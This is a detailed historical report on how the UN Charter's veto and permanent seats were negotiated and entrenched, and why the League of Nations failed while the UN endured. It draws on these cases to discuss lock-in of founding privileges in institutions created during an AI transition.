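# The Post-1945 International Settlement as a Precedent for Institutions Founded During an AI Transition

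## What was settled after 1945, and why is it cited in debates about AI?

The post-1945 settlement is the set of international institutions that the victors of the Second World War founded as the war ended, and to which most states still belong. Its core is the Charter of the United Nations, the 1945 treaty that created the UN, and two financial bodies that governments agreed on at a 1944 conference in Bretton Woods, New Hampshire. The International Monetary Fund (IMF) lends to countries that cannot meet their foreign payments, and the World Bank lends for reconstruction and development. The Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT), which opened for signature in 1968, belongs to the settlement by extension. In each case the leading founders gave themselves more rights than other members, and the most favoured of them can block changes to the rules that favour them.

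The UN is the clearest example of the pattern. Every member state has one vote in the General Assembly, but most of the Assembly's resolutions are not binding. The Security Council is much smaller, can order sanctions or military force, and its decisions bind every member. Ten of its fifteen seats rotate on two-year terms. China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States, known as the P5, hold the other five permanently, and each can veto any non-procedural decision by voting against it.

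Planning for the United Nations began years before 1945. Leo Pasvolsky, a State Department official, started work on a postwar world body in 1939, according to van der Merwe and Hadshar's *Research note on the UN Charter*, a rough and unreviewed study for Forethought, a research organisation that works on the transition to advanced AI. Planning stalled, then resumed in earnest in 1942. The four main Allies settled the outline at Dumbarton Oaks in Washington in 1944, and Roosevelt, Churchill and Stalin agreed on the veto at Yalta the following February, according to the Council on Foreign Relations. When delegates from fifty states met in San Francisco in April 1945, they had two months to debate the text, and the great powers had already settled its main points.

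| Date | Agreement | What it does | Whom it privileges |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 1944 | Bretton Woods conference | It set up the IMF and the World Bank. | Votes rise with the money a member subscribes, which favours the richest founders and above all the United States. |
| August–October 1944 | Dumbarton Oaks proposals | They gave the future UN its basic structure, including the make-up and powers of the Security Council. | The great powers that did the drafting reserved permanent seats for themselves and a place for France. |
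| Signed 26 June 1945, in force 24 October 1945 | UN Charter | It created the UN and gave the Security Council authority over threats to peace. | The P5 hold permanent seats and the veto. |
| Statute approved October 1956, in force July 1957 | International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) | The agency promotes peaceful uses of atomic energy and checks that states do not divert its help to military ends. | Its governing board keeps seats for the members most advanced in atomic technology. |
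| Opened 1 July 1968, in force 5 March 1970 | NPT | It bars the spread of nuclear weapons to states that lack them, and the IAEA verifies that those states comply. | Five states that had exploded a nuclear device before 1 January 1967 may keep their weapons while the treaty's disarmament pledge goes unfulfilled. |

Unlike the General Assembly, the IMF and World Bank weight their members' votes. Some planners had wanted weighted voting in the Assembly too, but the idea prevailed only at Bretton Woods, according to the Global Governance Forum's *The birth of the United Nations*. A member's voting share in the IMF depends mostly on its quota, the sum it subscribes to the fund.

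The IAEA is the loosest fit, because its outgoing board picks the members "most advanced in the technology of atomic energy", according to the encyclopedia entry *The International Atomic Energy Agency*, so a country that catches up can in principle earn a place. The NPT has no such opening. The five states that qualify as nuclear-weapon states by its cutoff date, which CVCE's *Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons* (1968) lists as the United States, the USSR, the United Kingdom, China and France, are also the five with permanent seats on the Security Council. They cannot have been given those seats for their bombs, because the first nuclear test was on 16 July 1945, three weeks after the Charter was signed.

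### Path dependence, founding privilege and lock-in

Debates about how long such arrangements last rely on a few technical terms, and a tennis club is enough to explain them.

Path dependence means that an early choice makes later alternatives harder to adopt, so the order of events shapes the outcome. For example, five neighbours start a sports club and build its courts on a field that one of them owns north of the town. Thirty years later most members live to the south, but the club has a clubhouse, floodlights and drainage on the northern field, and moving would cost far more than choosing a southern field would have cost at the start. *Expert Assessment* (2025), a study of AI's environmental risks, defines the term in nearly the same way. The usual reference in political science is a 2000 article by Paul Pierson. *Governing Artificial Intelligence as a Macro Socio-Technical Regime* (2026)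 summarises its argument that increasing returns, timing and the sequence of institutional steps make early trajectories hard to reverse. "Increasing returns" means that each investment in the northern field makes the next one there more worthwhile. Change is still possible, and the club could move if it had enough money and enough southern members pushed for it.

The five neighbours also write a rule reserving the courts for themselves on Saturday mornings. This is a founding privilege, a right that an institution's rules give to its first leading members. The Charter grants it by name, listing five states in Article 23, while the NPT grants it by date and the IMF largely by share. Such a privilege would not last long if an ordinary majority could vote it away, so the neighbours add that no rule may change unless all five agree. Similarly, Article 108 of the Charter requires two-thirds of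 the General Assembly and all of the P5 for an amendment. An institution could have a founding privilege without a veto over rule changes, or the reverse.

Lock-in is the hardest of the terms to pin down. *Expert Assessment* treats it as a strict form of path dependence in which a past choice puts the alternatives out of reach altogether. The philosopher Toby Ord, in his book *The Precipice* (2020), similarly has in mind a civilisation whose key aspects are "almost impossible to change". Lukas Finnveden, C. Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman chose a different definition in Forethought's *AGI and Lock-in* (2023), and it is the one that most of the AI discussion now uses. On their account a feature of humanity's long-term future is locked in at a particular time if two things hold:

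- before that time, there is notable uncertainty about how the feature will turn out in the long run;
- after that time, the uncertainty is much smaller, and only a much narrower set of outcomes still has a non-trivial probability.

The probabilities are meant to be those an extremely well-informed observer would assign after watching millions of civilisations like ours, though even this observer could not predict the weather.

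This version is preferable to Ord's because "impossible to change" raises the question of who is unable to change it. The five neighbours could give up their Saturdays at the next meeting, but they won't. The philosopher William MacAskill makes the same objection in Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025): a definition based on whether anyone could leave a state misses cases where the people in power are free to change things but keep choosing not to. The P5 are in that position, since they could amend the Charter this year if they all wanted to and enough other members agreed.

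Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman acknowledge one drawback of the definition, that it treats a rash decision and a settled, well-considered one alike. MacAskill adds that there is no sharp line between lock-in and ordinary path dependence, because nobody has fixed how much uncertainty is "notable" or how large a reduction is "significant". The definition also allows for a lot of change after lock-in. If the United States or China came to dominate the world, for example, its system of government might later change beyond recognition, but which country won could still have shaped everything afterwards.

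Scale is also a problem, because these writers care mainly about features that last for millions of years, and the Security Council's permanent seats have lasted only eighty. The definition becomes useful for 1945 if the horizon shrinks to decades. Van der Merwe and Hadshar tentatively judge that some kind of great-power veto was close to inevitable, whereas France's permanent seat was highly contingent and owed much to British lobbying. If they are right, the Charter removed little uncertainty about the veto. France's seat is the better example of lock-in, because the decision could easily have gone the other way in 1944 and no one has dislodged France since.

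### Three senses of "frozen"

Critics often describe the Security Council as frozen in 1945. They may mean the text of its rules, its list of privileged members or who has real influence, and evidence that one of these has stayed the same is weak evidence that the others have.

The Charter is close to a *frozen text*, one whose wording does not change. Van der Merwe and Hadshar count five amendments, all made between 1965 and 1973 to accommodate the new members that decolonisation brought in. The main one raised the number of elected seats on the Security Council from six to ten and left the five veto holders unchanged. The Japan Times (2025) dates it to 1963, when the General Assembly adopted it, but it took effect in 1965. Other founding texts have also changed a little; a note in the IAEA's *Statute* (1956) records three amendments by the end of 1989.

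An institution can change a good deal while its founding text stays the same. Peacekeeping, election assistance and the much wider remit of the UN's refugee agency all grew out of working practice, and American University's *The United Nations Turns 80* (2025) attributes more of the UN's development to practice than to formal reform. A provision can also stay in the text without being carried out. Article 43 commits members to negotiate agreements that would put national forces at the Security Council's call. *Silicon Sovereigns* (2025), a paper on AI and international law, traces the article to a compromise at Dumbarton Oaks, after the Soviet delegation had raised the possibility of a truly international force. Article 43 is still in the Charter, but members never concluded the agreements, and the committee that was to direct the forces was effectively defunct by 1948.

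*Frozen membership* means that the same parties keep the privileges. It can end even if the text stays frozen. Article 23 still lists the Republic of China and the Soviet Union, although the People's Republic of China has held the Chinese seat since 1971 and Russia took over the Soviet one in December 1991. Membership can also stay frozen when the text changes, as it did when the Council grew in the 1960s and kept the same five permanent members (P5). How frozen the P5 look depends on whether a successor government counts as the "same" member, which is debatable.

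*Frozen influence* is the strongest claim and the hardest to measure. It holds if the states that could get their way when the institution began can still do so now. The historian Keith Lowe, in *Hamstrung by history* (Engelsberg Ideas), thinks the Council's permanent seats are far from matching actual power. He puts Britain and France on a level with a dozen other nations, calls Russia a shadow of the Soviet Union, and finds that only the United States has kept its standing throughout. This is an essayist's judgment of world power, and parts of it are debatable (he does not yet count China as a political superpower). In the Council, a British veto still stops a resolution just as an American one does. So a privilege can preserve a state's influence over one body's decisions while the state loses influence everywhere else, and the body can also lose importance. The Charter's drafters expected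 the UN to have a central role in economic affairs, for example, but in finance that role went to the Bretton Woods institutions.

In the tennis club, the rulebook might be exactly as the neighbours wrote it. One of the five might have sold her house, and her Saturday slot with it. The best players might have left for a newer club across town, where the founders have no say.

### The inference about AI

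In *What We Owe the Future* (2022), MacAskill compares history to molten glass, which takes many shapes while it is hot and then sets. A critic who quotes the passage in Crooked Timber's *On What we Owe the Future, Part 3* (2022) lists "early plasticity, later rigidity" among the book's contentious claims. Still, the postwar years seem to fit the pattern well. A world war discredited the old arrangements, a handful of governments quickly wrote new ones, and those have proved very hard to rewrite. *Architecture Without an Architect?* (2026), a paper on the global governance of AI, says bluntly that "major change in the institutions of global order requires crisis".

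An AI transition, meaning a period in which AI changes who holds power, might be another such moment. Much of the writing on it concerns artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can do all the cognitive work people do, though definitions vary. States may well respond by founding new bodies to oversee or build AGI. *Foundations for the Future* (2021), an early paper on designing AI governance institutions, warned that such bodies are hard to change once founded and that their composition will limit or spur later developments.

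Forethought's writers cite the UN for different purposes. Van der Merwe and Hadshar use it to examine how important international agreements come about. In a separate note, MacAskill proposed a one-month convention to draft treaties at the start of an "intelligence explosion", a very rapid, AI-driven acceleration in technology. He used the UN's founding as an analogy for how to invite other countries while the United States does most of the drafting, though he called the UN a near miss for meaningful global governance rather than a great success.

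Some writers on AI have a further reason to worry about how long founding rules last. In Forethought's *AGI and World Government* (2026), MacAskill and Hadshar argue that the first project to build AGI could become a de facto world government if progress is fast enough, in which case the voting rules on its board would matter far beyond the project. They therefore favour an interim arrangement whose founding rules members must renegotiate after a set number of years. In Forethought's *How to Make the Future Better* (2025), MacAskill gives the same advice for major new laws and institutions generally. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman hold that AI systems built to keep to an institution's rules could make it possible for that institution to last for millions of years, though they do not claim that this is likely.

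Together, these points explain why people now cite the postwar settlement in debates about AI. If a few months in 1945 fixed who would hold five permanent Security Council seats for eighty years, then institutions founded during an AI transition might preserve their first members' privileges for as long, or much longer. The rest of this report tests that inference, beginning with the League of Nations, which governments founded after the First World War and which did not last.

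## Why did the League of Nations collapse while the United Nations endured?

The League of Nations was the first worldwide organisation that governments founded to prevent war. Its founding treaty, the Covenant, formed the first 26 articles of the Treaty of Versailles and came into force on 10 January 1920. The Covenant gave the five leading victors of the First World War permanent seats on a small council, as the UN Charter did a generation later for the leading victors of the Second. By the end of 1939 only two of the League's five were members, and in April 1946 the remaining members dissolved the League.

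### How the League worked

Every member had one vote in the League's Assembly. UN Geneva's *Covenant of the League of Nations* reserves places on the smaller Council for the "Principal Allied and Associated Powers" (the United States, Britain, France, Italy and Japan) and lets the Assembly choose four more members.

Unless the Covenant said otherwise, Article 5 required every member represented at a meeting of the Council or the Assembly to agree to a decision, so Haiti could block a decision as easily as Britain could. Procedural matters needed only a majority, and two-thirds of the Assembly could admit a new member. The most important exception was in Article 15, which dealt with disputes likely to lead to a rupture. When the Council or the Assembly reported on such a dispute, the votes of the parties did not count, so a state could not block a finding about its own dispute.

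If a member went to war in breach of the Covenant, Article 16 required the others to treat this as an act of war against them all and immediately cut off its trade and finance. The Council could only recommend what armed forces each government should contribute. The other Council members could also vote to expel the offender.

The League's Covenant let any member leave on two years' notice if it had met its obligations, whereas the UN Charter has no exit clause. An earlier draft of the Covenant would have bound members for ten years and then let them leave on one year's notice. President Woodrow Wilson, who had asked for an exit clause, agreed to drop the minimum term and lengthen the notice, according to the Woodrow Wilson Presidential Library's *Documentary History*.

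The League was in some ways more adaptable than the United Nations. Its Council could create new permanent seats if a majority of the Assembly approved, and it did so for Germany in 1926 and the Soviet Union in 1934. The number of elected seats rose from four to eleven by 1936. Members also amended Articles 4, 6, 12, 13 and 15 of the Covenant between 1924 and 1926, whereas UN members did not amend the Charter in its first eighteen years.

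### How the great powers left

Seven states held a permanent seat on the League Council or had one reserved for them. The dates in the table come mainly from the Office of the Historian's *The Covenant of the League of Nations (Art. 1 to 26)*, the US State Department's annotated text. Its membership list and its notes differ by a day or so on when three of the withdrawals took effect, so the table gives only the month for those.

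| Power | Permanent seat | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| United States | Reserved in 1919 | The Senate rejected the treaty in November 1919 and March 1920. |
| Japan | From 1920 | It gave notice on 27 March 1933 and was out in March 1935. |
| Germany | From September 1926 | It gave notice on 19 October 1933 and was out in October 1935. |
| Italy | From 1920 | It gave notice on 11 December 1937 and was out in December 1939. |
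| Soviet Union | From September 1934 | The Council expelled it on 14 December 1939. |
| Britain and France | From 1920 | They stayed until the League dissolved in April 1946. |

The League's first setback was the United States' refusal to join. Membership depended on the Treaty of Versailles, which needed a two-thirds majority in the Senate. Henry Cabot Lodge, the Republican majority leader, proposed fourteen reservations, and Wilson rejected all of them. In November 1919 the treaty failed by 39 votes to 55 with the reservations and by nearly the same margin without them, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Senate Rejection of the Treaty of Versailles*. In March 1920 the version with reservations won 49 to 35, seven votes short of two-thirds. Only a dozen or so senators opposed the League in principle. Lodge's main complaint was about Article 10, which committed members to preserve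 one another's territory against aggression. A few days before the final vote, the Senate voted 56 to 26 for a reservation refusing any such obligation unless Congress ordered it, according to Voteview's *66th Congress > Senate > Vote 237*.

In September 1931 Japanese forces began to seize Manchuria, in north-eastern China. The following month Japan's single vote defeated a Council resolution asking it to withdraw, because the Council was acting under Article 11, which required unanimity. China then invoked Article 15 and took the dispute to the Assembly, where Japan's vote did not count. On 24 February 1933 the Assembly found against Japan, with only Japan voting no. The League imposed no sanctions, and its members agreed only not to recognise the regime Japan had set up. A month later Japan gave notice that it would leave the League, complaining of the Assembly's "gross errors".

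Hitler's government walked out of a disarmament conference on 14 October 1933, saying that the heavily armed states were denying Germany equal rights by refusing to disarm. Five days later it gave notice that it was leaving the League, a decision that had little to do with the League's voting rules.

Italy invaded Ethiopia, a fellow League member, in October 1935. The Council found on 7 October that Italy had broken the Covenant, and members then imposed economic sanctions. The sanctions left out oil, and Italy occupied Ethiopia anyway. Members lifted them in July 1936. Italy later left the League too, though it paid its dues until its notice ran out.

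The Soviet Union attacked Finland on 30 November 1939 and refused to attend the Assembly that met to discuss the attack. Two weeks after the invasion, at its last meeting, the Council declared that the Soviet Union was no longer a member. (The timeline in van der Merwe and Hadshar's note misdates the expulsion to 1940.)

Smaller states were leaving too. According to the Office of the Historian's list, 18 of the 63 states that ever belonged had left by 1944, and 11 of those were in Latin America or the Caribbean. Brazil gave notice in 1926, after failing to get a permanent seat alongside Germany. France nearly left. The Vichy government gave notice on 19 April 1941, and Generals Giraud and de Gaulle telegraphed in mid-April 1943 to cancel it, days before it would have taken effect.

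The Assembly met for the last time in April 1946 and dissolved the League with effect from 19 April, on the grounds that the UN Charter had created an organisation with similar purposes and that most League members already belonged to it. "Collapse" is a slightly misleading word for what happened in 1946, because the League had stopped mattering to security by the end of 1939 and governments closed it once they had a replacement. According to FutureLearn's course text *Founding of the UN*, the victors wanted a similar but formally separate organisation. Of the two strongest victors, the United States had never joined the League, and the Soviet Union was the only state the League had expelled.

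### What has endured

The UN has endured with a Charter that is "frozen" in the first of the three senses, meaning that its text has hardly changed. The League collapsed even though its Covenant was easy to amend. This is some evidence against the common idea that flexible institutions last longer than rigid ones, though two cases cannot settle the question.

The Security Council's five permanent members have also stayed the same, if successor governments count, and none has left the UN. This is the sharpest contrast with the League, which retained two of a possible seven great powers.

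It is doubtful that the UN's influence has endured, because the Security Council often cannot act on the wars that matter most to its five permanent members. The UN has endured as a body that nearly every state belongs to, but much less as one that decides whether great powers go to war. Most explanations of its survival explain why the great powers never left.

### Does a veto keep great powers inside?

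The most common answer is the veto. No majority can order sanctions against a permanent member, so none of the five has a pressing reason to leave. The American Historical Association doubted that any of them would have ratified a Charter that let the Security Council impose sanctions on them. TIME's 1950 news report *Bend or Break?* said the US Senate would have refused to ratify the Charter without the veto. According to the Global Governance Forum, Soviet officials did not object to a collective security body as long as it rested on great-power unanimity.

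A great-power veto doesn't easily explain why the United Nations outlasted the League, because the League's great powers already had one. Wilson (1919), in *The Pueblo Speech*, told a crowd in Colorado that the League could adopt no policy without American consent. He was right on most matters, since Article 5 of the Covenant generally required unanimity, but the Senate still voted against joining. Van der Merwe and Hadshar write that Congress had rejected the League because it lacked a veto, which is hard to square with Article 5. All eighteen states that left the League had the same power to block its decisions, and they left anyway.

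A better version of the argument starts from the exception in Article 15 of the League's Covenant. Senator Harry New told Wilson that the United States would have no vote in disputes that directly concerned it, according to a news cable in Papers Past's *Wilson's Campaign to Save the League of Nations*. The cable is garbled at the crucial word, but the Covenant supports this reading. The great powers' immunity was therefore new in 1945. The League's rules let any member block any decision except one about its own conduct. The UN's rules take that power away from ordinary members and let the five permanent members use it even when they are the ones accused, at least where punishment is at stake.

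The League's loss of Italy and the Soviet Union fits this version, and its loss of Japan fits partly. Japan and Italy left after the League made findings against them that they could not block, and expelling the Soviet Union required only the votes of the other Council members. Under the Charter, a permanent member in any of these positions could veto sanctions and its own expulsion. But Japan left over an Assembly resolution that imposed no sanctions, and the Charter lets the General Assembly pass such resolutions against any state. The General Assembly condemned the Soviet Union over Hungary in 1956 and Russia over Ukraine in 2022, and the country stayed in the UN both times. Germany does not fit, since it left over disarmament.

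The Office of the Historian says Germany, Italy and Japan left the League to free themselves from the Covenant's obligations. If so, a state bent on conquest may leave whatever the voting rule, and the veto helps retain only states that already see some value in belonging.

In January 1950 the Soviet delegate walked out of the UN Security Council because the Republic of China, whose government had fled to Taiwan, still held the Chinese seat. North Korea invaded the South in June, and with no Soviet delegate there to use the veto, the Council called on members to help South Korea. The delegate returned on 1 August. Absent members had also lost their veto in the League, because its unanimity rule counted only the members present, but Germany and Japan left anyway. Unlike them, the Soviet government cared what the Council did next. It also stayed in the UN that autumn, when the United States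 and six other states proposed a plan to bypass the veto, which TIME thought the most significant event in the UN's history.

It is also unclear how indispensable the veto was at the start. Robert A. James writes in *The San Francisco Conference and the Evitable UN Vetoes* (2024) that delegates did not settle its existence or scope until the last few days of the conference. This casts some doubt on the claim that no great power would have signed without it, but doesn't refute it, since a government can bargain over a condition it would never have given up.

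The P5's immunity probably explains why the UN has never had to choose between its rules and one of its strongest members. The League faced that choice three times in seven years and lost the member each time. Immunity does not explain why the P5 have wanted to belong at all.

### Did American membership save the UN?

Another explanation is that the United States joined the United Nations, having never joined the League. The Senate approved the UN Charter in July 1945 by 89 votes to 2. A League trade embargo under Article 16, by contrast, did not bind the country that was becoming the world's largest economic power.

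The veto helped produce that vote, so the two explanations overlap, but other things had changed since 1920. The Council on Foreign Relations says many Americans concluded after Pearl Harbor that Wilson had been right. Roosevelt had also learned from Wilson's quarrel with the Senate and brought senior Republicans into the planning early, according to van der Merwe and Hadshar.

American membership surely mattered to the UN's finances and standing, but it does little to explain why the Soviet Union stayed in an organisation where, for the first decade or more, the United States could usually count on a majority. UNESCO, the UN's education and culture agency, also carried on without the United States from 1984 to 2003. But the Security Council would be harder to run without its strongest member, and an analyst at the Council on Foreign Relations thinks that whether the UN collapses as the League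 did depends largely on domestic American politics.

### Did nuclear weapons do the work?

On a more sceptical view, the UN's rules had little to do with its survival. The League collapsed in a world war, and the UN has not faced one because two superpowers with nuclear weapons were too frightened to fight each other directly. If they had fought, no voting rule would have kept both of them in the organisation.

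Japan, Germany and Italy had all given notice that they were leaving the League by the end of 1937, nearly two years before war broke out in Europe, which counts against explaining its collapse by the war alone. The war did discredit what was left of the League and put the victors in a position to replace it. Bipolarity, the division of power between two dominant states, cannot fully explain the UN's survival either, because it ended in 1991 and the UN has lasted for more than three decades since. Nuclear deterrence is not open to that objection, because it continued after 1991. It explains less about the years before August 1949, when only the United States had the bomb, but four years without a great-power war need no special explanation so soon after 1945.

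The absence of war between great powers was probably necessary for the UN's survival. It cannot be sufficient, because the League lost Japan and Germany before any great power was fighting another. How much nuclear weapons contributed to the long peace is still disputed.

### Did the UN survive because it was useful?

The last explanation is that the UN was also useful to states other than the great powers. It had 51 members in 1945 and 144 by 1975, according to the University of Texas at Austin's *The United Nations*, and it now has 193. Most of the newcomers were former colonies. For a new state, a seat in the General Assembly was public proof of independence, and the UN's agencies provided practical help with health, refugees and development. The Century Foundation (2020), an American think tank, credits the UN's longevity partly to the Charter's loose wording, which left room for such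 work.

Indonesia is the nearest thing to a test because it left the UN. President Sukarno announced the withdrawal in January 1965, after Malaysia, with which Indonesia was in armed conflict, took a seat on the Security Council. He planned a rival conference of "new emerging forces", but no other state followed Indonesia out. Sukarno lost power to the army in 1966, and that September Indonesia announced that it would resume cooperation. The UN treated the episode as a pause in cooperation, so Indonesia did not have to reapply for membership. This suggests that leaving had become unattractive to a new state, but the change of government explains the return equally well, and the UN made returning easier by overlooking the exit.

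The League's technical bodies are a harder case for this explanation. British planners in the 1940s considered the League's social, economic and humanitarian work its great success, according to Engelsberg Ideas' *Dumbarton Oaks* (2024). The UN took over the League's activities on refugees, health, drug trafficking and intellectual cooperation, as UN Geneva describes, and former League staff helped to build the new organisation. The International Labour Organization, founded alongside the League in 1919, became a UN agency in 1946. The work survived because it was useful, but its usefulness did not save the League.

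Usefulness to new states also explains little about the UN's first ten years, when the main danger was a walkout by one of the great powers. Most of the new members arrived from the mid-1950s onwards, after the UN had survived the Korean War and the worst early years of the Cold War. Its usefulness to them does explain why the UN became nearly universal, and perhaps why it would now be hard to replace.

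### Was endurance bought with inaction?

Several critics accept that the veto kept the great powers in the UN but object to the limits it placed on the organization. The international lawyer Richard Falk argues that the UN has survived partly because its members and officials respect the limits on its authority and keep it away from vital national interests. A 1947 New Zealand parliamentary paper, in Papers Past, complained that the veto and the amendment rule meant the UN was born "with its hands manacled and its feet fettered". The Harvard Crimson (1946) considered agreement among five great powers as hard to reach as agreement among fifty small ones. Participants in a Carnegie Endowment discussion (2024) called the veto the Security Council's central problem and said that the threat of one alone leads even elected members to censor themselves.

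The League's record supports part of this. Italy left after the League imposed sanctions on it, and the League expelled the Soviet Union as punishment. But Japan left over a report, even though the League had done little against it. The unanimity rule did not always hold the League back, either. The Century Foundation says that a single rogue state could stop the League from acting, which was true of the Council in October 1931 but not of the Assembly in 1933 or the sanctions of 1935. The League reached a verdict on both Manchuria and Ethiopia, but its strongest members would not risk war to enforce it.

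The same reluctance would presumably have limited the UN even without a veto, so the veto doesn't explain every failure to act. The Security Council's inaction is concentrated in cases that involve a permanent member or its ally. An analyst at the Council on Foreign Relations wrote that the system worked in Syria, "just not for the Syrian people". The Security Council has still imposed sanctions on North Korea and Iran with the agreement of all five permanent members, and the UN's agencies keep working while it is deadlocked.

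The claim is therefore right about sanctions and force against the P5 themselves, which the Security Council has never ordered. No one knows whether an attempt would have broken the UN. The nearest historical evidence is Italy, which left the League seventeen months after the sanctions against it ended.

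## How did the veto enter the Charter, and why has nobody been able to remove it?

The veto that shields the Security Council's five permanent members from UN sanctions goes back to American drafts of 1943. The Charter's drafters later added an amendment rule that lets any one of the five block the veto's abolition.

### From Washington to San Francisco

Once American planning resumed in 1942, a State Department subcommittee met 45 times in nine months, and Roosevelt had a preliminary draft by March 1943, according to van der Merwe and Hadshar. Officials still disagreed about the basic design. Sumner Welles, the under secretary of state, wanted to spread authority among regional blocs, while his superior, Cordell Hull, wanted one central body. Welles had to resign that August over a looming personal scandal, and after that Pasvolsky's drafts kept to a single organisation, as James recounts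 in *The San Francisco Conference and the Evitable UN Vetoes*. By 29 December 1943 the draft had an assembly of all members, a secretariat, a court and a small council for security matters, in which the "Big Four" (the United States, Britain, the Soviet Union and China) each held a veto.

Roosevelt thought of the four powers as policemen. In a radio talk on Christmas Eve 1943, he promised that no aggressor could start another world war as long as they stuck together. James suggests that listeners might have taken this to imply that the powers would have vetoes in case they fell out, though a falling-out seemed unlikely at the time.

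The four governments agreed on most of the structure at Dumbarton Oaks in the autumn of 1944, but they left the Security Council's voting rule open. (Van der Merwe and Hadshar mistakenly list voting procedures among the points agreed there.) The Soviet delegates wanted each great power to keep its veto even in its own disputes, while the Americans and British wanted parties to a dispute to lose their vote. Roosevelt brought a compromise to Yalta in February 1945, and Stalin accepted it. A party to a dispute would abstain when the Council was only recommending a peaceful settlement, but would keep its vote, and therefore its veto, when the Council considered sanctions or force.

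The great powers at San Francisco treated the Yalta formula as inviolate, TIME reported in June 1945, but they spent most of a week arguing about what it meant. The formula exempted "procedural matters" from the veto without defining them. The Soviet Union held that one permanent member could veto even the discussion of a dispute. It gave way in early June and accepted that discussion needed only a procedural vote, according to minutes of the American delegation published by the US State Department.

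The great powers then issued a joint statement to reassure everyone else. According to another set of US State Department minutes, the Chinese asked during the drafting for a sentence saying that the formula gave the permanent members no new right, since the League's permanent members had always had a veto. This was only partly true, because the League took away a party's vote in the most serious disputes. Less reassuringly, the statement also said that if members disagreed about whether a question was procedural, that preliminary decision was itself subject to the veto. A permanent member could therefore veto twice, first to stop a question from counting as procedural and then to defeat the resolution.

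Smaller states objected loudly. According to TIME, Alfonso García Robles of Mexico called the arrangement "a system of order in the forest" for keeping the mice in their place. Herbert Evatt, Australia's foreign minister, became their best-known spokesman, and Dee's *Dr H.V. Evatt and the Negotiation of the United Nations Charter* quotes a New York Times tribute to him as the most effective voice of the small powers. His main achievement was winning the General Assembly the right to discuss anything within the scope of the Charter. The Big Five conceded this on 20 June, according to *The San Francisco Conference* (2020), and it became Article 10.

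On paper, the small states could have blocked the veto, because the conference's committees needed a two-thirds majority for each provision and 17 of the 50 delegations could have defeated it. They could not have replaced it, because the Dumbarton Oaks powers could each refuse amendments from the others, and the Charter could not take effect until all five future permanent members had ratified it. Blocking the veto would have meant having no organisation at all. The small states were also divided. The Nation's *San Francisco Conference* described some small client states siding with their patrons. The Americans were also intercepting other delegations' cables, so they knew those delegations' reservations in advance.

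### How much of this was inevitable?

Van der Merwe and Hadshar judge that the veto was close to inevitable, that France's seat was not, and that the veto's broad scope may have been somewhat contingent. They spent only 20 hours on their note, so these judgments are worth checking.

The judgment about the veto itself holds up fairly well. James's title seems to contradict it, but he applies "anything but inevitable" to the number of vetoes, who held them and what they covered. He does complain that most histories present the veto as a foregone conclusion, but the great powers' last-minute arguments at San Francisco were about its scope, and none of them offered to do without it. Van der Merwe and Hadshar add that governments in 1945 expected the UN to have serious armed forces at its disposal, which gave any government that might face those forces more cause to want a veto.

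France's seat does look contingent. Churchill wanted a second European power to offset American influence, and the French had to be persuaded to accept the seat. The number of permanent members was not fixed either. During the Dumbarton Oaks talks, Roosevelt also proposed a permanent seat for Brazil, which Brazil still seeks, but he dropped the idea when the British and Soviet delegations opposed it.

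The paper's account of the veto's scope is its weakest part. It places the turning point after 1945, when it says the United States and the Soviet Union both began to use the veto on matters unrelated to war and peace "within a couple years". The Soviet Union did, blocking membership applications from 1946 onwards, but the United States did not cast its first veto until 1970, on Southern Rhodesia. The Charter's wording was also broad from the start. The veto applies to every decision that is not procedural, and the joint statement of June 1945 let a permanent member decide doubtful cases in its own favour. If the scope could have been narrowed, it would have been at Yalta or San Francisco, but the most likely alternative at San Francisco was a wider veto that also covered discussion.

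### How the Charter protects the veto

Four articles of the Charter matter here. Article 23 names the permanent members and bars a retiring elected member from standing again immediately.

Under Article 27, any nine of the Council's fifteen members can decide a procedural matter. Other decisions need nine votes "including the concurring votes of the permanent members", and a party to a dispute must abstain when the Council is trying to settle it peacefully. One permanent member's "no" can therefore defeat a resolution that the other fourteen members support.

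The phrase "concurring votes" literally means that all five permanent members must vote yes. In practice, an abstention by a permanent member does not block a resolution, a custom that began in 1946 and that the International Court of Justice accepted in a 1971 advisory opinion. A permanent member can thus let a measure pass without endorsing it, and the ten elected members could adopt a resolution if all five permanent members abstained. This custom is the main way the veto has become milder since 1945, and it required no amendment.

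Article 108 governs amendments, which take two steps:

1. Two-thirds of the members of the General Assembly adopt the amendment. Two-thirds of 193 is 128.67, so it needs 129 votes.
2. Two-thirds of all UN members, again 129, ratify it under their own constitutions, and these must include all five permanent members.

Under Article 18, most important questions in the Assembly need two-thirds of the members "present and voting", but Article 108 requires two-thirds of all members to adopt a Charter amendment. Staying away or abstaining therefore has the same effect as voting no, and any 65 states can block an amendment. The permanent members have no special power at this step. *Реформа Совбеза ООН*, an explainer on Council reform in the Russian magazine Эксперт, claims that all five must also vote in favour in the Assembly, but in 1963 the Assembly adopted an amendment with only one of them in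 favour. All five must then ratify an amendment, however, and the Charter sets no deadline, so a permanent member can block it by not ratifying.

If every UN member except Russia voted to delete the veto from Article 27 and ratified the change, the veto would remain. The other 192 could not solve this by first rewriting the amendment rule in Article 108, because that would also need Russia's ratification. They could not expel Russia either, because it could veto its own expulsion.

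Article 109 also allows a general conference to review the whole Charter, but all five permanent members would still have to ratify any change it recommended. Calling a conference requires the votes of two-thirds of the Assembly and nine members of the Council, up from seven before an amendment took effect in 1968. Van der Merwe and Hadshar mistakenly write that either two-thirds of the Assembly or seven Council members can call one. The veto does not apply to the Council's vote. In 1945 at least one permanent member still had to agree, because the Council had only six elected members. Now it has ten, so nine of them and 129 states in the Assembly could call a conference against the wishes of all five permanent members.

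The small states had won a promise in Article 109 that if no review conference had met by the Assembly's tenth annual session, in 1955, the question of holding one would go on that session's agenda. A simple majority of the Assembly plus any seven Council members could then approve a conference. The Charter guaranteed only this vote, though histories often say it scheduled a conference for 1955. In November 1955 the Assembly voted to hold one "at an appropriate time" and set up a committee to propose a date, but the committee never did. The great powers were deep in the Cold War and could refuse whatever a conference produced, so there was little to gain from convening one.

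### The one enlargement

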